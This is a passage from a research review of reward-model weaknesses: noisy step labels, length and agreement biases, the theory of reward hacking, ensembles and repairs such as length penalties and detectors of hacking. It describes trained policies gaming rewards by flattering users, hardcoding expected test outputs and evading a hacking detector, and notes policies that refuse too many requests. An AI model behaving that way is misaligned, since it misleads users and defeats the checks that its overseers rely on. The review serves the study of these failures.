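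If every reward were negative, the sum would be less than one. So if training leaves the chosen answer with a reward of −0.1 and the rejected one with −0.5, some other answer must have a positive reward and rank above the chosen one, even though nobody has compared it with either.

This weakness is specific to the implicit reward, but it also depends on training with pairs. If the model is instead trained on answers labelled "correct" or "incorrect", the loss can directly penalise a negative reward for a correct answer.

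### Step labels that measure the chance of success

Process reward models need a label for every step, and many developers estimate the labels from K sampled continuations of the solution. In the notation of *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, with a⁽ᵏ⁾ for the final answer of continuation k and a* for the correct one, the soft and hard labels are

$$\hat y^{\text{soft}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a^{(k)}=a^*],\qquad \hat y^{\text{hard}}=\max_k\mathbb{1}[a^{(k)}=a^*]$$

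Both measure whether the model can reach the right answer from that step, not whether the step is correct. On a hard problem, a continuation from a correct step might succeed only 10% of the time. With eight continuations, all fail 43% of the time, and the correct step is labeled "incorrect". If the model recovers from a wrong step equally often, that step is labeled "correct" 57% of the time.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compares three sources of labels. For the paper, researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team trained process classifiers with 7 billion parameters and tested them on best-of-8 selection across seven benchmarks and on ProcessBench. In ProcessBench, the model has to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones.

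| Source of labels | Solutions | Best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The labels from the judge and from sampled continuations cover the same solutions, so those two rows compare the labels directly. The model trained on sampled labels did better on the easy GSM8K problems but much worse on the competition problems in Omni-MATH, where it accepted only 54.4% of correct solutions, compared with 95.4% for the model trained on the judge's labels. We would expect this if continuations often fail on hard problems even when they start from correct steps.

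A model trained on Math-Shepherd, an older dataset that also uses sampled continuations, had the opposite problem. It accepted 95.0% of correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors.

Best-of-8 selection reverses the order of the three sources, but the scores differ by only one point, and none of the models beat majority voting, which scored 66.2. The Qwen researchers attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. Selection counts these as successes, so a model gains nothing by finding the faulty steps and may score lower. Such solutions were more common on harder problems.

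Some process models also behaved like outcome models. For four of the released models, including Math-Shepherd and Skywork, the final step had the lowest score in over 40% of solutions, so the final answer often determined the whole solution's score.

The main fix was to keep a solution only if the judge and the continuations gave the same location for the first error. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, and the resulting model did about as well on ProcessBench as the one trained on all of the judge's labels. *Athena* (2025) applies a similar filter without a judge, keeping a step only if continuations from a weak model and a strong model lead to the same label. This removes labels that depend on the strength of the model, but errors can remain because both models may fail after a correct step.

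Researchers disagree about soft labels. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses them because they preserve uncertainty, and argues that labels near 0.5 have less influence on training. The Qwen researchers found hard labels substantially better after filtering, and object that a soft label can give a correct step a value below 1. Soft labels are suitable for a score meant to estimate the chance of success, but not for one meant to identify errors.

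Developers who mark every step from the first error onward as incorrect only have to find that error. Some use binary search, which needs fewer continuations, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes. But if a wrong step happens to lead to a right answer, the search moves on to later steps and misses the error.

Other reward models have noisy labels too. Lambert and colleagues cite accuracy ceilings of 60% to 70% on older preference datasets, caused by disagreement among annotators. Outcome models trained with an answer key also learn to accept solutions that reach the right result through faulty steps, and a judge trained only on verdicts can be rewarded for a correct verdict even when its critique is bad. Sampled step labels share this problem and can also mark a correct step as wrong.

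### Which weaknesses do hybrids inherit?

| Design | Score varies between samples | Needs a reference model | Learns from step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process classifier | No | No | Yes |
| Trained generative process model | Yes, if it writes a check | No | Yes |
| LLM judge prompted to check steps | Yes, if it writes a check | No | No |
| Implicit process model | No | Yes | No, if trained on whole answers |

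The Qwen researchers also tested two implicit process models called EurusPRM, which were trained on labels for whole answers. This training avoids the noise of sampled step labels, but the models' ProcessBench F1 scores were only about 31. Even on GSM8K, they classified only 42% and 44% of correct solutions as correct. Their lowest score was often at the final step, so a process model can behave like an outcome model without training on sampled step labels. Their training differed from that of the other models in several ways, so the low scores can't be attributed to the implicit form.

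Judges prompted to check steps also avoid noisy training labels. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, reached an F1 of 87.9, compared with 73.5 for the best 7-billion-parameter process classifier in the test. But Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored only 45.5 as a judge, so using a judge does not guarantee accurate error detection.

A trained generative process model has weaknesses of both generative and process reward models, though they are not always as severe. Its score varies if it writes checks, and it needs step labels, though Lee and colleagues found it less sensitive to wrong labels than the process classifier. Filtering its written checks can also cause the shortage of long training examples described earlier.

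Scoring steps may make critiques more reliable. A pairwise judge that guesses is right half the time. A model checking a five-step solution must either identify the first wrong step or report no error, so a uniform guess among these six options is right only one time in six. A correct verdict is therefore better evidence that the model found the real error. Researchers could test this by comparing the model's written checks with human explanations of each error, as Wang and colleagues did for pairwise judges.

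## Why do different designs share weaknesses, and do repairs or combinations remove them?

A missing reference model harms only implicit rewards, but rewording, length and empty answers cause problems for several kinds of reward model. Four explanations could account for these shared weaknesses. All four could be true, and different weaknesses may have different causes.

| Explanation | What should remove the weakness | What should leave it in place |
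|---|---|---|
| Designs learn from the same preference data, with the same accidental patterns | Data without the pattern | A different base model |
| Designs start from the same base models, with the same representations | A different base model, or enough preference data to outweigh it | A different preference dataset of the same size |
| Designs share a target, because all learn from judgements that only approximate quality | Better judgements | More judgements of the same sort |
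| Training finds any gap between reward and quality | Less optimisation, or a reward that matches quality | Repairing one error at a time |

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A theorem supports the explanation based on optimisation. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if a change of policy can raise the expected proxy while lowering the expected true reward. They prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

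The theorem assumes a fixed environment and a policy that can shift its probabilities by small amounts in any direction. The expected reward is then a linear function of how often each outcome occurs:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Two linear functions that never move in opposite directions must be positive multiples of each other, apart from a constant. A reward model can therefore rank every answer correctly and still give a higher average reward to a worse policy. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, so its ranking accuracy is 100%. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average quality of 1 and an average reward of 1. A policy that gives the best answer 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time has a higher average reward, 1.2, but a lower average quality, 0.8.

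Useful unhackable proxies do exist if the choice is limited to a finite set of policies. In the example, the reward will never mislead a user who can only choose among three policies that each give one fixed answer. The theorem also shows only that a harmful change exists, not that training will make it. Unrestricted training on this reward would end with a policy that always gives the best answer.

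The result applies equally to all four kinds of reward model, so it explains why none of them is safe from hacking in principle, but not why they share particular weaknesses, such as a preference for length.

### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Christian and colleagues provide the most direct test of the base model's influence. They found that Llama-based reward models favour words about achievement, while Gemma-based ones favour words about relationships. Because a base model might give some words more probability in any context, they also tested a prompt asking for the worst thing ever. The preferences reversed, as expected if they reflect values rather than word familiarity. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, however, the difference between the two families was in the same direction for good and bad things, so word familiarity could explain it.

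They then trained classifiers from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data with the same settings. With Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the source of the data made little difference but the amount did. About 100,000 pairs largely removed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but classifiers based on Qwen still differed from both.

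More data may not close the gap if training also protects the base model's abilities. Two released classifiers, one from each family, still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had kept the matrix that predicts tokens and added a penalty to preserve the ability to write text. Generative reward models also keep that matrix, so they might inherit more from the base model than ordinary classifiers do, but Christian and colleagues did not train any.

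The log ratio that had revealed the same preference in the base models was a weighted one. For a token with probability p under one model and q under the other, Christian and colleagues' score is

$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\ln q-\ln p)$$

The weight in front of the log ratio keeps very rare tokens from dominating the score. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, while one that rises from 0.3 to 0.6 has a log ratio of 0.69. Multiplying by the weight gives scores of about 0.000003 and 0.31. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model has no such weight, so a few rare tokens can account for a large part of the reward.

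By this score, the contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" appeared in all 21 pairings of models from the two families. The contrast mostly grew with model size, so using a larger base model does not remove it.

### What reward models learn from the data

The base model explains less about why reward models agree with the user. In Fein and colleagues' tests, two classifiers that different developers built on the same Llama model differed by 27.5 points in how often they followed a user's wrong suggestion. Two of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter classifiers, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, differed by only 7.1 points. These results suggest that preference training matters more than the base model for this weakness, although each comparison uses only one pair of models and the two developers' training differs in more than data.

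Deliberately adding a pattern to the training data gives firmer evidence. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a dataset in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." accompanies correct answers, so a reward model can learn to reward the phrase instead of correctness. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) mixed different amounts of flattery into the training data, then tested reward models on answers that were flattering but wrong. Classifiers trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss were generally the least accurate on natural examples, particularly when the data contained a lot of flattery. Classifiers trained on the same data with other objectives lost less accuracy, so the pattern in the data doesn't fully determine what a reward model learns.

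Agreement earns higher rewards in practice too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used many prompts that contained a user's misconception, and for each one scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models with various architectures gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on a substantial share of the prompts.

It is harder to say whether such patterns are accidents of particular datasets or part of human judgement. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis of two large collections of human choices, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, in which the longer answer was the one people chose 57.1% and 57.7% of the time. If people everywhere slightly prefer longer answers, a new dataset will contain the same pattern, and the cause is the human judgement that the different models are all trained to predict. But some of those longer answers were presumably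 better, in which case a reward model should learn part of the pattern.

Sometimes the weakness clearly comes from the training target. Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarisation policies on a reward for factual consistency with the source, and the summaries became too short. A short summary makes few claims that could be wrong, so it deserves a high consistency score even when it leaves out the main point. A reward model with a different design, trained on the same judgements, would also reward it.

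### Do errors cancel when reward models are combined?

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should remove many of those mistakes. Suppose three models each rank 20% of pairs wrongly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 10.4% of pairs. If they fail on the same pairs, the vote is still wrong on 20%. The improvement from an ensemble therefore indicates how much its members' errors overlap.

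Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in 2023 with two types of ensemble, each with five classifiers. In the first, the classifiers shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In the second, each classifier was pretrained separately, with a different seed but the same architecture and text.

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change if a constant is added to all of a classifier's scores, so different classifiers can score the same answers at different levels. Suppose one classifier gives two answers 6 and 5 and another gives them 0 and 2. If the user takes the lower score for each answer, the second classifier decides alone, only because its scores happen to be lower. Before combining scores, Eisenstein and colleagues therefore had to remove this offset. They added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls every classifier's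 scores towards the same centre.

They combined the classifiers' scores by taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises answers on which the classifiers disagree. Taking the minimum worked less well. Both types of ensemble beat single classifiers, and the type whose members were pretrained separately did better. This supports the explanation based on shared base models, since some errors came from the pretraining run and combining separate runs helped to cancel them.

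An ensemble could correct the error when one classifier overrated an off-topic reply, but not when all of them overrated a long reply that didn't answer the question. Policies trained with the ensembles still wrote overly long summaries when the reward came from preferences about summary quality, and chat policies still overused formulaic layouts. The classifiers shared their preference data, pretraining text, architecture and target, so we can't tell from these experiments which of these caused the remaining errors.

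*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison of policies trained with several rewards. It measures three kinds of hacking: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, writing long answers, and passing coding tests by tricks such as hardcoding the expected output. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

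| Reward used for training | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Tricks in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| One classifier | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Average of several classifiers | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Classifier retrained on answers on which an ensemble disagrees | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Classifier retrained on a hacking policy's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
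| Classifier with a detector of hacking | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Averaging the classifiers prevented 53% of the increase in sycophancy, 61% of the increase in length and 31% of the increase in coding tricks. Their errors therefore partly cancelled, though least for code. Beigi and colleagues argue that methods based on disagreement miss the remaining errors because the classifiers share biases from their training data. They did not test this explanation by training ensemble members on different data.

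The ensembles in both studies contained only classifiers. An ensemble of classifier, generative and process models would also vary the design, so any errors it removed beyond those removed by varying the seed could be attributed to the design. Results for single models can't replace this test. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, classifiers and trained generative models each lost about 12 points under paraphrasing, but the losses could have been on the same pairs or different ones. A mixed ensemble would also need a common scale. Having each model vote on each pair would provide one, but would ignore the sizes of the gaps between scores.

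### A length penalty with side effects

Repairs can also test the explanations. If a bias is a separate defect, correcting it should not change other behaviour. But if training exploits any available weakness in the reward model, a policy that can no longer gain from one bias may start exploiting another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with rewards from a Skywork classifier and subtracted a penalty for each of the answer's n tokens:

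$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

With λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points. The researchers trained four policies for each value of λ, then asked them to answer general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and state their confidence in each answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
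| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended without lowering MMLU accuracy, but it also made the policy less accurate on open questions and more confident in its answers. Training without the penalty had neither of these last two effects, so the penalty caused them. The rate at which the policy gave up correct answers under pressure did not change significantly.

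Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that optimisation then exploits the classifier's preference for confident answers. Their results support only part of this account. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 points of that increase came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers also didn't measure whether confidence contributed more to the reward after the penalty. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the repair had a side effect than that optimisation moved from length to confidence. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

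Another experiment they cite used the same type of penalty with a different reward model and three other policies. Quality still fell late in training, this time because the policies refused too many requests. The researchers found this by reading answers, and they did not compare these runs with training without the penalty.

### Why a repair can pass its test and fail in use

Repairs to reward models are usually fitted and tested on a fixed set of answers, but the policy learns from the rewards for answers it writes itself. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on fixed answers can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that causes a new bias or removes useful information, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases with identical rewards, qualities and features on the test answers. Only the policy's starting point differs, yet the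 repair succeeds cleanly in one case, succeeds with side effects in another and fails in the other two.

To tell the cases apart, one needs to train a policy π with the original reward and a policy π′ with the repaired one, and then compare their answers:

$$\Delta_j=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j],\qquad \Delta J=J(\pi')-J(\pi)$$

Here φ_j is an unwanted feature other than the repaired one, such as expressed confidence, and J is average true quality. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on repairs and found none that reported both quantities for a stated list of features. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Even the full comparison can rule out side effects only on the features measured.

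A repair for length bias illustrates the problem without policy training. The method estimates the average reward for answers of each length, across all prompts, and subtracts it. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words with rewards of 1.0 and 1.1, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words with rewards of 2.0 and 2.1. A straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.42 per 100 words. Subtracting this line reduces the overall correlation between length and reward to zero, but the longer answer to each prompt goes from 0.1 ahead of the shorter one to 0.32 behind it.

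Lamparth and colleagues found something similar when they applied this method to five classifiers and had each pick the best of 64 answers to AlpacaEval prompts. The average size of the correlation with length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three classifiers went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. The answers picked after the repair won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with those picked before it.

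The linear correction from Fein and colleagues did better. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five classifiers and improved the picks of four, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. The AllenAI classifier's win rate was only 46.2%. That classifier also did worse with the other method, so its sensitivity to length may have carried useful information.

### Length and sycophancy in the same representation

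A repair for one bias could also reduce another if the reward model represents both biases similarly. Beigi and colleagues found signs of this for length and sycophancy. They trained one policy to earn high rewards from a fixed classifier while training a small network, the Auditor, to recognise that policy's hacks. The Auditor takes only the classifier's hidden representation of an answer as input and estimates the probability A that the answer is genuine.

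Training the detector requires examples of hacking, and a high reward alone doesn't identify them because good answers also earn high rewards. Beigi and colleagues compared each answer with a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. They selected answers that earned a higher reward than the chosen answer, but whose representation differed from the rejected answer's in a different direction than the chosen answer's did. They also gave the hacking policy a bonus for evading the detector, so the detector had to keep learning.

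Lamparth and colleagues measured each detector's performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a random genuine answer above a random hack (0.5 is chance). Tested on the type of hack they were trained on, the detectors scored 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for code. Detectors trained on sycophancy or length scored 0.75 to 0.77 on the other of those two, but detectors transferred to or from code scored only 0.55 to 0.62. The researchers interpret this as showing that length and sycophancy hacks occupy nearly identical regions of the representation. The scores fit that interpretation, but a detector could also transfer because it has learned a general sign of hacking that is weaker in code.

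In a final round of training, the detector reduced the reward of suspicious answers:

$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y)=r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

With γ = 2 and the average values Beigi and colleagues report, a genuine answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and a hack with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula works only for positive rewards, because it would raise the hack's reward from −2 to about −0.09. A classifier's raw scores may therefore have to be shifted above zero first.

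This repair also reduced a bias that the detector wasn't trained on. A detector trained only on length hacks lowered sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, almost as far as the 38.4% reached with a detector trained on sycophancy. One trained only on sycophancy cut answer length from 347 to 178 tokens. Repairing one bias may strengthen another, but these results show that it doesn't always.

One bias can also lead to another without similar representations. Training a policy to hack coding tests raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, even though the two hacks have clearly different representations. The connection here probably lies in what the policy learned rather than in the reward model.

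The link between length and sycophancy may also depend on the task. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, length hacks were longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posts by people the forum judged to have behaved badly. Replies that endorsed the behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not. In such conversations, a length penalty could favour agreement.

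Beigi and colleagues attribute the detector's advantage over retraining to continuous monitoring, whereas a retrained classifier is a one-time fix. But they froze the detector before the final training, so the gated reward was also fixed. A better explanation may be that the detector uses information in the representation that the classifier's score ignores. Longer training might still produce answers that the detector fails to flag. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss hacks that follow the direction of the preference data, so it can't be expected to correct a faulty target.

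### Training a process model against an adversary

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) sets up a similar contest for scoring steps. A generator is trained to turn a correct step from a maths solution into a wrong step that the process model accepts. It gets +1 for succeeding, 0 if the process model detects the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The process model gets +1 for judging a step correctly and −1 for judging it incorrectly. Half of the solution steps it trains on are correct, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that it can still detect earlier kinds of error.

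Both models start from Llama 3.1 8B and are trained on the MATH dataset. Juneja and colleagues used the process model to choose each step of a policy's solution from up to five candidates. They report that accuracy rose by an average of 3.4 points over the best earlier process model, and by 5.3 points on problems unlike the training data. The table compares their model with ReST-MCTS, a process model whose step labels come from a tree search. Each cell gives the accuracy with ReST-MCTS first, then with adversarial training.

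| Policy | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.6 → 91.4 | 69.1 → 70.3 | 84.3 → 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.0 → 91.0 | 68.3 → 73.0 | 84.7 → 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.2 → 91.4 | 70.3 → 74.4 | 84.3 → 90.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.4 → 80.0 | 50.7 → 53.1 | 40.3 → 44.0 |

Adversarial training did not improve accuracy on MATH500, whose problems resemble the training data, but it did on both less familiar sets for every policy. It also helped slightly in science, where the two GPT-OSS policies gained 1.7 and 1.2 points on SciBench. The variety of errors in training seems to matter most when the problems are new.

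New problems don't necessarily contain new types of error, though. The generator can only corrupt one existing step at a time, so it can't produce solutions that repeat correct facts, leave out the decisive step or consist of a single opening sentence. Policies learned to write these kinds of answers in earlier experiments. The accuracy figures don't show which errors the process model catches, so its resistance to such answers is unknown.

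The labels could also train the process model to reject valid steps. A program labels each generated step by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution, so it could mark a valid step that takes a different route as wrong.

### Repairs tested on more than one kind

If the same repair works on two designs, the weakness probably has the same cause in both. Few repairs have had this test.

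| Repair | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Classifier, implicit reward | Shorter answers with both, but other problems or some length bias remain |
| Adversarial training | Classifier, process model | Less hacking in one, better selection in the other |
| Penalty on scoring paraphrases differently | Classifier | Smaller loss of accuracy after rewording |
| Removing a direction from the representation | Classifier | Works for length and confidence, but not for agreement |
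| Averaging over seeds | Classifier | Less hacking, but shared errors remain |
| Detector of hacking | Classifier | Less hacking, including some types not in its training |
| Extra examples of empty answers | Generative | Almost no empty answers accepted |
| Hiding part of the rubric | LLM judge with rubric | Slower decline in quality |

The length penalty has the most informative results, and it did not solve the whole problem for either DPO or a classifier. In experiments cited by Lamparth and colleagues, adding the penalty to DPO made the policies' answers shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implicit reward of those answers in 11 of 12 settings. With a classifier, the penalty reduced length but also lowered accuracy on open questions.

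The adversarial training results are harder to compare because one set of experiments measured how much a policy hacks, while the other measured how well a process model guides the choice of steps. Training a policy against the process model from Juneja and colleagues, then measuring how much it hacks, would provide a matching test.

Most of the other repairs could transfer with little change. A generative reward model that answers "Yes" or "No" has a hidden representation at the point where it gives its verdict, so Fein and colleagues' correction would apply directly. Implicit rewards are harder to correct because they depend on a representation at every token, and correcting those representations would also change what the policy writes.

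### Where the explanations remain entangled

Shared data and a shared target are hard to separate as causes of the weaknesses, because every dataset records somebody's judgements. If new judgements from the same sort of annotator produce the same bias, the cause could be the target or a habit of those annotators. Telling them apart requires a different type of judgement, such as checks by experts with enough time to verify each claim.

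Base models and preference data are also not fully separate sources of bias, because most reward models start from instruction-tuned models, which developers have usually already trained on preferences. A bias that seems to come from the base model may therefore come from earlier preference data. Christian and colleagues could rule this out for the difference they found between Llama and Gemma, because it was already present in the versions without instruction tuning. Nobody has traced the biases towards length, confidence or agreement back in the same way.

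Training data may explain why a prompted LLM judge and a classifier share a bias, even though the judge was not trained on the classifier's dataset. Language models often supply the labels in such datasets, and the judge may have learned from similar data during its own instruction tuning.

Optimisation can't be tested separately from the other three explanations, because it needs an existing error to exploit. It can explain why a small bias has large effects and why a policy finds new weaknesses after a repair but not where the errors come from.

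Planting a pattern in the training data would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could add the phrase "Yes, you are right." to most of the correct answers in one of two copies of a dataset, then train all four kinds of reward model on each copy from two base models. With three seeds for each of the 16 combinations, this would take 48 reward models. Comparing reward models trained on the two copies would show the effect of the data, and comparing kinds and base models would show the effects of design and pretraining. Training a policy against each reward model would then show whether the phrase becomes more common in the policy's outputs, and removing the phrase's influence from the reward would show whether another bias takes its place.
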